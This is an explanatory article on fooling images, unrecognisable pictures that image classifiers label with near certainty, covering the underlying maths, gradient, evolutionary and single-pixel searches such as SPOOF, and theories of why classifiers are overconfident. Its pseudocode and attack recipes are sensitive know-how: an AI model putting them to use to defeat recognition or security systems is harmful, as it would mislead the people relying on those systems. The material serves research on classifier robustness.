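# Fooling images in deep classifiers, and the use of generative priors to avoid them when generating images

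## Image classifiers, confidence and fooling images

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into named classes. A fooling image is a picture that people cannot recognise but that a classifier assigns to one class with near certainty. It may look like television static or a field of stripes, and the classifier may still put the probability of "lion" above 99 per cent. The name comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), who had hoped that their search for high-scoring images would produce recognisable ones. Most attempts to generate a picture by raising a classifier's output also produce fooling images.

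Fooling images can cause false positives in recognition systems. Nguyen and colleagues imagine someone getting past a security camera by presenting noise in place of a face. Researchers also commonly generate images from a network to see what it has learned, and fooling images can mislead them.

### Images as points, classifiers as functions

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with three for each pixel giving its red, green and blue values. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high therefore consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, like the two that locate a place on a map, so the image is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. This image space contains every possible picture of that size, including photographs, scanned pages and patterns of static. Changing one colour value a little moves the point a little along one axis.

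A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a list of scores, one for each class. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, write it as a map from 3 × H × W real numbers to N numbers, where H and W are the image's height and width in pixels and N is the number of classes. For ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most experiments in this field, N is usually 1,000. The function is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the adjustable numbers in these steps, called weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced the much-studied classifier AlexNet, describe their network as a differentiable function of its input. This means, roughly, that one can calculate how a very small change in any input number will change the output.

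The raw score that the network computes for a class is that class's logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A final step called softmax turns them into probabilities. Writing z_c for the logit of class c, the probability of that class given the image x is

p(y = c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and the results for all classes add up to 1. This probability is the classifier's confidence in the class. Suppose a classifier with only three classes computes logits of 5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "fox". The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the confidences come out at 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent.

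Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three leaves the confidences unchanged. The confidence in "dog" can therefore rise without any more evidence of a dog. If the other two logits fall to −5 while "dog" stays at 5, the confidence in "dog" becomes 99.99 per cent. The confidences must also add up to 1, so an ordinary classifier cannot reject a picture as none of the above. At best, it can spread its confidence evenly when given a meaningless input, which over 1,000 classes means 0.1 per cent each.

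Nguyen and colleagues ran their version of AlexNet on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which the network had not trained on. Its median confidence in the top class was 60.3 per cent overall, 86.7 per cent when that class was correct and 33.7 per cent when it was wrong. Confidence is therefore some guide to correctness on real photographs, which is why people are inclined to trust it. But a fooling image classified with 99 per cent confidence scores higher than the median correctly classified photograph.

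### Following the gradient to a new image

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The images stay fixed, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how each weight should change to reduce the network's errors. The same algorithm can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which is used to change the image while the weights stay fixed. This image gradient has 150,528 entries for the image size above, and each entry gives the direction and strength of one colour value's effect on the chosen output. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes the derivative as showing how to change a pixel's colour to make a neuron more active.

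In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximate a class score near a given image as a linear function, with the gradient supplying the coefficients. The approximation fails further from the image because the network is highly non-linear, so making a large change to the image requires taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

Repeating those steps is activation maximization, the search for the input that most excites a chosen unit of a network. A unit (or neuron) is any one of the numbers that a network computes along the way, and its activation is the value it takes for a given input. The unit may be a class output or something deep inside. The method goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Writing a(x) for the unit's activation on image x and ε for a small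 step size, the rule is

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

and one starts from some image x_0, applies the rule over and over, and stops when the activation is high enough or patience runs out. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still gives the rule in this form. It is hill climbing on a landscape with many peaks, so it reaches a high point near the start and carries no guarantee of finding the highest one.

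*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a precedent for the idea in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. One could likewise search a large photograph collection for the pictures that most excite a unit in an artificial network. But if the top picture shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. A synthesised image ought to contain only what the unit responds to. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which examines how reliable such images are, collects researchers' hopes for them, beginning with the wish of Erhan and colleagues to understand "the nature of the functions learned by the network".

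A search for an image can maximise either the target class's logit or its softmax probability, and there are published arguments for both. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because a search on the softmax output can succeed merely by lowering the other classes' logits, as in the three-class example. They also tried the softmax and found the resulting pictures less striking. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a risk in maximising the logit. An image that raises the "hartebeest" logit will probably also raise the "impala" logit, possibly by more, since the two antelopes look alike. Maximising the softmax probability, or its logarithm, favours an image that is specifically a hartebeest, so it is the more direct target for someone who wants the classifier to give one class high confidence.

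Neither choice makes the picture recognisable. The same survey shows a search that starts from random pixels and changes them to increase the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The output unit becomes highly active and CaffeNet labels the image "bell pepper", but the image is fine-grained coloured noise in which nobody would see a pepper.

### Fooling images and adversarial examples

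Fooling images are related to the better-known adversarial examples, which are recognisable images that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The altered copy can look identical to the original, yet the network labels it as another animal. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change r such that the classifier gives the image x + r a chosen wrong label and every pixel value stays within its allowed range. With this method they got AlexNet to label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an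 ordinary image file.

According to the 2019 survey, activation maximization easily produces an adversarial example when it starts from a real photograph, and a fooling image when it starts from random pixels. Starting from a blank image also works. Gupta and colleagues begin with a completely black picture and report high-confidence fooling in classifiers much newer than AlexNet, including ResNet-50 and the transformer-based ViT-B/16.

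An adversarial example has a correct label that anyone can see, but the classifier gets it wrong. The image must also stay close to its original for the demonstration to be meaningful. A fooling image has no original, and none of the available labels is correct, so the error lies in the classifier's confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use an older name for such inputs, "rubbish class" examples, meaning degenerate inputs that a person would not put in any of the training categories. They write that the classifier should ideally spread its probability almost evenly across the classes for such an input.

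They also measured how far a classifier can be from that ideal on images that nobody has searched for. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For 98.35 per cent of them, the network put more than half of its probability on a single digit, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8 per cent. The digits were unevenly distributed, with 45.3 per cent of these false positives classified as 5 and none as 8. Noise therefore usually produced a confident answer, but getting a particular digit takes at least a little searching. MNIST is also a far simpler problem than ImageNet, so these figures can't be assumed to hold there.

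Gupta and colleagues consider fooling images in some respects a more severe failure than doctored photographs, since a nearly empty picture contains nothing to justify the classifier's confidence. Someone defending a deployed system might well consider doctored photographs worse, because they pass human inspection and a square of static generally does not. For someone trying to generate pictures, fooling images are the main obstacle, as the search usually begins without a photograph. Some fooling images do show traces of their class to a viewer who already knows the label, so the boundary is not perfectly sharp.

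### How little of image space natural images fill

Three probabilities help to say what goes wrong. The confidence p(y|x) answers the question "given this image, how likely is each label?" It takes the image for granted. A different quantity, p(x), says how plausible the image is in the first place, whatever its class (strictly it is a probability density, since colour values can vary continuously). The joint probability p(x,y) says how plausible it is to meet this image together with this label, and it is the product of the other two:

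p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x)

An ordinary classifier outputs only p(y|x), which doesn't show whether p(x) is low. For a patch of static, p(y = lion | x) may be 0.99 while p(x) is so small that their product, the joint probability, is negligible. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a model of the joint probability might be harder to fool, since one could discount the confidence wherever p(x) is low. They could not test the idea on ImageNet because the generative models available then could not handle images that large.

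Nearly all of image space is static or something like it. With 256 levels for each colour value, the number of different 224 × 224 images has more than 362,000 digits, and pixels drawn at random practically never form a meaningful picture. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated how many independent numbers are needed to describe the images that do occur. Their method uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours in the collection, because how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance depends on the dimension of the set they lie in. For ImageNet, they estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they counted, whereas each 224 × 224 image has 150,528 coordinates. They checked the method on dog images from a generator with only ten numbers free to vary, and the estimates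 settled around ten.

Many researchers therefore picture natural images as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface of few dimensions inside the full space. Images away from this surface are called off-manifold. In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) build an image generator on this assumption. They place clean images on the manifold, whereas noise spreads through all the dimensions of the space. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is controversial, and a single smooth surface is probably too simple a picture. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found that both the probability of an image and the local dimension around it vary considerably with its content.

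p(x) is also easy to misread as a measure of quality. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) describes how a density model fitted to real photographs gives high probability to those of sparse, simple scenes and low probability to those of dense textures. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) reports the same ordering in a model of small ImageNet pictures, where the most probable samples typically show a single object on a plain background. A sharp photograph of gravel that a person would recognise at once may therefore get a much lower probability than a dull photograph of a plate on a table.

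The task is to find an image that the classifier assigns to a chosen class with high confidence and that a person would recognise as that class without seeing the label. The classifier's output measures the first condition and provides a gradient towards it. No formula exists for the second, so a model of p(x) usually stands in for it. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) describes the product p(x) p(y|x) as two experts who must both be satisfied, one judging whether the picture looks like a real image and the other whether it belongs to the class. The paper warns that without a good p(x), the search may end at an unrecognisable image with a high p(y|x).

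## Producing a fooling image

Someone who has a classifier's weights can make a fooling image with a few lines of code and no model of natural images. Without the weights, they can usually still make one by submitting images and reading the confidences, but this takes many more attempts.

### Gradient ascent on the class probability

Nguyen and colleagues applied activation maximization to AlexNet's class outputs. They started from the average ImageNet image, a nearly featureless blur, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one brightness step. They then applied the usual update rule, with the target class's softmax probability as the activation:

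x_(t+1) = x_t + ε ∂p(y = c | x_t)/∂x_t

They repeated the step until the confidence reached 99.99 per cent. In pseudocode:

```
x ← average training image + noise (s.d. 1/255)
repeat:
    p ← confidence in class c for image x       (forward pass)
    if p ≥ 0.9999: return x
    g ← gradient of p with respect to x         (backward pass)
    x ← x + ε · g
```

The noise is there to break symmetry. Different noise samples lead to different final images for the same class because each run climbs to a different local maximum.

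Differentiating the softmax formula shows what each step does. Writing p_c for the confidence in the target class and z_j for the logit of class j,

∂p_c/∂x = p_c ( ∂z_c/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂z_j/∂x )

The bracketed term raises the target's logit and lowers the average logit of all the classes, weighted by their current probabilities. At the start of a search with 1,000 classes, the factor p_c in front may be around 0.001, which makes the first steps tiny. Following the gradient of log p_c instead removes this factor without changing the direction.

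Nothing in this loop measures whether the image looks like anything. Simonyan's group had earlier published images made in a similar way, with some recognisable dog faces and fox ears, but did not report the classifier's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the work to measure that confidence, and found that it reached 99.99 per cent on images that were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty such as L2 decay made the images somewhat clearer and usually lowered the confidence slightly.

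The search for a fooling image can also start from a photograph. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, takes a correctly classified picture and changes it along the gradient that keeps its label. Whenever the image is too close to the original, a second step moves it to a set distance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, the classifier ResNet-18 kept the right label at nearly 100 per cent confidence while the pictures turned into coloured noise. Five volunteers, who were allowed to answer "cannot tell", named 88 per cent of the objects correctly at a distance of 2.5 and 8 per cent at a distance of 16, though the second figure rests on only twelve judgements. Random noise of the same size hid the objects from people about as well, so the gradient's contribution was to preserve the classifier's confidence. Borji found that confidence also stayed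 unchanged in ResNet-152, a much deeper network, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

Searching for images on which two classifiers disagree can fail in the same way. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, describe earlier work that used pixel gradients for this search. When both classifiers had been trained against adversarial examples, the search often produced pictures that people could not recognise.

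### Evolving images from the outputs alone

An evolutionary algorithm needs only the network's confidences, whereas gradient ascent requires access to its weights. The algorithm maintains a population of images, changes them at random, and keeps the changed copies that score better.

Nguyen and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, which searches for images for all the classes at once. It stores the best image found so far for each class. At each iteration it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs the classifier on the result. The new image replaces the stored image for any class where it gets a higher confidence score, even if its parent was stored for a different class. For example, an image that evolved as a lizard can become the starting point for a snake.

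The first set of images used direct coding, in which the algorithm stores and mutates every pixel value separately. Each value started as uniform random noise. At first, each value had a one in ten chance of changing in a mutation, and this rate halved every 1,000 generations. The target was LeNet, a small network trained on the MNIST digits. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced unrecognisable images for each digit that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence.

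MNIST has only 60,000 training images and LeNet might have overfitted, so the group repeated the experiment on AlexNet, which had trained on 1.3 million photographs. Direct coding did much worse there. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59 per cent, though 45 classes had images that scored 99 per cent or more and looked like static.

The second set came from compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). A CPPN is a small neural network that draws a picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. It takes the coordinates x and y and returns a brightness, or a hue, saturation and brightness for colour images. Its units apply functions such as sines, Gaussians and sigmoids (S-shaped curves), which give the picture its regularities. A sine of y repeats from top to bottom, producing horizontal stripes. A Gaussian of x has the same value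 at equal distances left and right of the centre, producing mirror symmetry. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran et al., 2026) describes a version that also receives each pixel's distance from the centre, which makes radial patterns easy to draw.

Evolution starts from CPPNs with no hidden units, then adjusts their connection weights, swaps their functions and adds units. Because a mutation changes the network rather than individual pixels, it can alter the whole image in a coordinated way, while a mutation under direct coding only adds more noise.

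CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, visitors evolved CPPN pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents. This produced images that people could name, and AlexNet's first label for them was often related to the name the breeder had given. Nguyen and colleagues tried CPPNs for this reason. But when they replaced human choice with AlexNet's confidence, five runs of 5,000 generations produced many unrecognisable images that AlexNet classified with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. The median confidence was 88.11 per cent, about the same as for photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly, and the runs had a quarter as many generations as those with direct coding. The limits of CPPNs can't explain the failure to produce recognisable images, since CPPNs had drawn them when people did the selecting.

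Earle and colleagues later reran Picbreeder with vision-language models (systems that take both images and text) choosing the parents. Adding more distinct simulated users made the collection more varied, but also produced more nondescript, noisy and, in their words, "potentially adversarial" images. The experiment had no target class, so it is only loosely comparable.

AlexNet's confidence in the evolved CPPN images was lowest for dogs and cats, which make up well over a hundred of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations but did not determine which is right. AlexNet was trained on far more pictures of these animals, so it may have overfitted less on them. Alternatively, an image that scores high for one breed may also score high for similar breeds, which lowers the softmax confidence for each, as happens with the hartebeest and the impala.

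### What the evolved images contain

The CPPN images are abstract, but they share features with their classes. The "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. MNIST images classified as 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those classified as 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. A few images (a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard) look quite like their class.

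Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the search, which rewards features that distinguish a class from the other 999 and doesn't require the rest of the object. Within a run, closely related classes ended up with similar images. Three kinds of lizard shared one pattern, and three kinds of small, fluffy dog shared another. Separate runs found different patterns for the same classes, so there are many ways to fool the same network about any one class.

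Many of the images repeat a single element. This could be a side effect of CPPNs, which produce repetition easily, or the repetition could raise the classifier's confidence. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the classifier again. In many images the confidence dropped slightly, so the extra copies did add to the score, but a few copies were enough for most of it. Photographs rarely show a fox with many pairs of ears, and a classifier that checked the overall arrangement of an object should be less confident about such an image. They conclude that these networks tend to learn local features more than global structure. The test covered hand-picked images and one network, so it is only suggestive evidence for that claim.

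### Do the images fool other networks?

Fooling images made for one network often fool another, which suggests that they are not just an accident of one network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues evolved 1,000 CPPN images for each of two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 64.4 per cent of the images made for one network got the same top label from the other, but only 6.1 per cent of the images received at least 99 per cent confidence from both.

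Changing the architecture reduced the agreement further. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a deeper and more accurate network, gave the same top label to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet and 17.3 per cent of those evolved for AlexNet. Both rates are still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random labels.

They also evolved images against three networks at once, scoring each image by the average confidence of CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had images with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent, and the median over all classes was 65.2 per cent. For the average to reach 90 per cent, each network's confidence must have been at least 70 per cent, so these images fooled all three. But CaffeNet and AlexNet are closely related, so the ensemble was less varied than three unrelated networks would have been.

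Images that look like noise seem to transfer much less well than CPPN images. Borji tested the dissolved ImageNet photographs made with ResNet-152 on another network, VGG-16. As the distance from the original grew, the share that kept its label fell from 81 per cent to 13, then 1, then zero. The CPPN images probably transfer better because their colours and textures are features that many networks learn from the same photographs. Someone generating images can therefore catch many failures by checking the results with a second classifier that plays no part in the search. The three-network experiment shows that adding that classifier to the search gives weaker protection.

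### Changing single pixels on a black canvas

The original experiments left it unclear whether static that fools a classifier is hard to find in general or whether AlexNet, now a very old network, was resistant to it. In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues reran both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

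With the original settings, Gupta and colleagues obtained AlexNet medians close to the published ones, at 90.81 per cent for CPPNs and 25.89 per cent for direct coding. These settings amount to about 2,000 queries per class for CPPNs and 8,000 for direct coding, where a query is one run of the classifier on one image. When the group raised both budgets to 50,000 queries per class, the AlexNet median for direct coding rose to 99.91 per cent, so the low figure from 2014 was mostly due to stopping the search early.

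Their own method, SPOOF, is simpler than either. It has no population and no gradient, and it works on one image per class:

```
x ← black image
repeat 50,000 times:
    x' ← copy of x
    pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels
    set that value in x' to a random number between 0 and 1
    if confidence in class c is higher for x' than for x:
        x ← x'
return x
```

This is greedy hill climbing, since it keeps every improvement and never accepts a worse result. Most proposed changes fail, and the image stays nearly black. An earlier method that also changed a few pixels on a blank canvas used a more elaborate evolutionary search, but it failed on ImageNet.

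The table compares the three searches at 50,000 queries per class. The confidences are for the target class, over all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Classifier | Search | Median confidence (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Pixels changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN evolution | 99.15 | 91.43 | 100 |
| AlexNet | Direct coding | 99.91 | 93.76 | 100 |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85 | 75.42 | 2.35 |
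| ResNet-50 | CPPN evolution | 81.82 | 72.77 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | Direct coding | 79.51 | 71.52 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02 | 79.53 | 1.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN evolution | 92.41 | 87.23 | 100 |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct coding | 99.49 | 99.13 | 100 |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61 | 99.41 | 3.62 |

On ResNet-50, SPOOF reached a median confidence of 98.02 per cent by changing about one pixel in eighty. The mean was only 79.53 per cent, so the harder half of the classes must have averaged about 60 per cent. The same arithmetic gives a little over 50 per cent for the harder half on AlexNet, where both evolutionary searches did better than SPOOF. ViT-B/16 had no such gap, and SPOOF needed only 13,700 queries per class to reach a median confidence of 95 per cent. ViT-B/16 was also the easiest of the three to fool with noise of any kind, so a more accurate classifier is not necessarily harder to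 fool.

SPOOF is also fast. The full run over 1,000 classes took 0.58 hours for ResNet-50 on Nvidia H200 processors, compared with about 75 hours for the long CPPN search. SPOOF worked best from a black canvas, a little more slowly from a white one, and worst from random static. It could still fool classifiers that had been fine-tuned on fooling images, but it took longer.

### Newer vision models

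ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, and many current systems use encoders, which return an embedding instead of class probabilities. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises the image's content. Programs compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) adapts the pixel search to encoders under the name SPOOK. The program starts from a white canvas and keeps a change only if it brings the image's embedding closer to a target, such as the embedding of the words "a photo of a irish water spaniel".

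They tested it on CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, and on DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. With CLIP, changing an average of 0.29 per cent of the colour values produced an image closer to its intended ImageNet class than to any of the other 999 in 94.1 per cent of cases. These images had a mean similarity of 0.33 to the class caption, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class. With DINOv3, the image was closest to its intended class in 85.8 per cent of cases. Changing the same number of values at random left the success rate at chance, so the effect came from the search. The method also worked on BiomedCLIP, a medical encoder. Nearly blank canvases had a mean similarity of 0.51 to chest X-ray reports, compared with 0.41 for the X-rays that belonged to those reports.

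These are not strictly fooling images, because ranking first by similarity is a weaker result than a confidence of 99 per cent. But they show that the vulnerability extends beyond classifiers with a softmax output.

The same experiments also showed clear limits. When the search began from random static instead of a white canvas, success fell to about 0.1 per cent on both encoders. Even with a black canvas, the best choice for SPOOF, success on CLIP fell to 35.3 per cent. Larger versions of DINOv3 were harder to fool: success fell from 96.5 per cent for the smallest of three models to 72.5 per cent for the largest. The images hardly transferred between models, and only 1.1 per cent of those made for one version of CLIP worked on another version that divides pictures into larger patches.

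The images were also fragile. Saving them as JPEG files at quality 75, a common setting, cut the success rate from 93.8 to 14.1 per cent on CLIP and from 82.8 per cent to zero on DINOv3. Cropping them to the central 90 per cent was about as damaging. A search that scored every candidate after random crops and compression might well find sturdier images, but Gupta, Pandya and colleagues did not try one.

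## Why classifiers are confident far from real images

Gradient ascent, evolution and single-pixel changes are very different searches, yet all produce unrecognisable images that classifiers accept, so the cause probably lies in the classifiers. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the network could easily have given unrecognisable images a low confidence in every class, or the searches could have stalled at poor local maxima. Researchers' explanations concern how classifiers divide up image space, add up many small contributions, and behave far from the data, and which features they need to tell classes apart.

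### Class regions are larger than the classes

The usual training loss is −log p(y|x), averaged over the training images. It depends only on the network's confidences on those images, so a network can achieve a low loss whatever it outputs for other inputs. But softmax also returns a confidence for every other input, so the network divides all of image space among its classes.

The explanation that Nguyen and colleagues favoured starts from the fact that an ordinary classifier is a discriminative model, which learns boundaries between classes without learning where the images of each class lie. In a high-dimensional space, the region on the "lion" side of the boundaries can be far larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy. If a search is rewarded only for getting deep into that region, nothing keeps the search near the photographs.

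Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimensions of these high-confidence regions in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* They used classifiers of CIFAR images, which have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. They started from a training image outside the target class, picked d random directions, and let a gradient search move only along combinations of those directions. They looked for the smallest d at which the search reliably reached 50 per cent confidence in the target class.

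The size of d indicates the size of the region because two randomly placed flat shapes usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space. In three dimensions, for example, a random line nearly always hits an infinite plane (1 + 2 = 3) but nearly always misses another line (1 + 1 = 2). A region that a search can reach with d random directions therefore has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d. Fort and colleagues use a theorem from high-dimensional geometry to extend the rule to curved regions.

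For a ResNet with more than 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, every class region had an effective dimension above 3,000. Fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any class. A vision transformer also had class regions of very high dimension. For the photographs in a single class, three different methods gave estimates of about 4.5, 98 and 260 dimensions, all far below 3,000.

These measurements support the region-size explanation, with some reservations. A confidence of 50 per cent is much lower than the 99 per cent of a typical fooling image. The search as described also does not limit pixel values, so the regions may include points that are not valid images.

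Better classifiers generally had larger regions. Their effective dimension rose with the width of the network and with the number of training images, which ranged from 250 to 50,000. It was lower for networks trained on shuffled labels, which cannot generalise. A classifier probably needs broad regions to recognise photographs it hasn't seen, but broad regions can also contain fooling images. Averaging the outputs of several networks was the only improvement that made the regions smaller.

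Discriminative training may not be the whole cause, however. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a classifier that had also learned to model the digit images, and it misclassified 97.5 per cent of adversarial examples made from MNIST. They did not test it on fooling images. The size of a region also doesn't explain why confidence inside it reaches 99.99 per cent instead of staying near 51.

### Many small changes add up

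Goodfellow and colleagues explain the high confidence by the nearly linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. Take a class whose logit is a plain weighted sum, z = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input. Changing the image by η changes the logit by w·η. If no input may change by more than ε, the best choice is to move each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The logit then rises by

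ε Σ_i |w_i| = ε m n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The limit on each change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total effect grows with n.

Suppose a 224 × 224 colour image starts with all 1,000 logits at zero, so that every class has a confidence of 0.1 per cent. There are 150,528 inputs. Let the average absolute weight be 0.01, and change each input by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is between two and three brightness steps. The target logit rises by

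150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15.05

If the 999 rival logits stay at zero, the confidence becomes

exp(15.05) / (exp(15.05) + 999) ≈ 0.9997

or 99.97 per cent. On a plain grey image, the change would be a faint texture.

The result depends on all the changes being aligned with the weights. If each input instead moved up or down at random by the same amount, most of the contributions would cancel, and the logit would typically shift by only about 0.04 (for weights of equal size). With the same weights, halving the image's width and height would reduce the logit's gain to 3.76 and the confidence to about 4 per cent, because there would be fewer inputs. The weight of 0.01 is only illustrative, and in a real classifier some rival logits would rise too.

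Linearity also makes confidence grow with distance from the boundary. Suppose a two-class linear classifier is 95 per cent confident at a point one unit from the boundary. Ten units away, its confidence is within a trillionth of 100 per cent, even if no training image is nearby.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are built from nearly linear parts because engineers choose parts that are easy to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When the researchers moved an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along the sign of the gradient, each of the ten logits followed a line made of nearly straight pieces. The wrong labels persisted over a wide range of distances, and the predictions became extreme once the image was unrecognizable.

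Their noise experiments also suggest that linearity, rather than depth, causes this confidence. A softmax regression, which has a single linear layer, put more than half of its probability on one digit for 59.8 per cent of the noise images. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points in the space, did so for none of them. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, while MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so about two-thirds of the values were outside the valid range. The results are therefore better evidence about points far from real images than about images with valid pixel values.

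A nearly linear function should also be easy to increase by following its gradient. On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues added a single gradient step to random noise and counted a success when the chosen class reached 50 per cent confidence. The success rate averaged 75.3 per cent over the ten classes, with individual rates from 24.7 per cent for aeroplanes to 100 per cent for frogs and trucks. They concluded that the stripes and symmetry in the evolved images came from the search method and weren't necessary for fooling.

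Later work has challenged the linear explanation, mostly for adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for finding every straight piece of a ReLU network's output along a line between two images. If the strict form of the explanation held, a photograph and its adversarial copy would lie on the same piece. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the line between them crossed many pieces, more than a random line of the same length did. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250 per cent on average. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were more linear, with up to five times fewer pieces. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also cites evidence that less linear classifiers are no more robust.

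*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), Tanay and Griffin rejected it as "insufficient" and "unconvincing". They proposed instead that the learned boundary extends beyond the data and tilts so that it lies close to the natural images. This is compatible with the region-size explanation, because the training data do little to determine where the boundary lies in regions far from the images.

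These objections are strong evidence against the claim that the slope stays constant from a photograph to an adversarial example, but weaker evidence against the explanation of fooling images. Activation maximization recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can work even if the slope changes many times during the search. It only needs many small gains to be available at each point, and with 150,528 inputs they usually are.

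### ReLU networks at a great distance

For ReLU networks there is a proof that confidence becomes extreme far enough away. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider an input x multiplied by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a ray from the origin. Their theorem states that for almost every x there is a class k for which

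p(y = k | αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The network may contain fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units (which shrink negative numbers instead of removing them), and average or max pooling. Its last layer before softmax must be linear. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it splits the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides, and inside each region the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, for a fixed matrix V and vector a. The theorem also requires that no region's V has two identical rows, because the logits of those two classes would differ by a constant throughout the region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

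The proof has three steps:

1. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the ray stays in one region for good.
2. In that region the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. Each logit is now a straight line in α with slope v_k·x. The rows differ, so one class has the steepest slope, except for a set of inputs x with zero volume where there is a tie.
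3. The confidence in the steepest class k is 1 / (1 + Σ_(l≠k) exp(α(v_l − v_k)·x + a_l − a_k)). Every α in the sum has a negative multiplier, so all the exponentials shrink to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help because the slopes still differ. Hein and colleagues prove that an RBF network's confidences in the different classes, by contrast, become nearly equal far from the training data.

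The theorem alone does not explain fooling images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so all valid images fit inside a cube, and a ray from the origin leaves the cube after a finite distance. High confidence might begin only outside the cube, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge.

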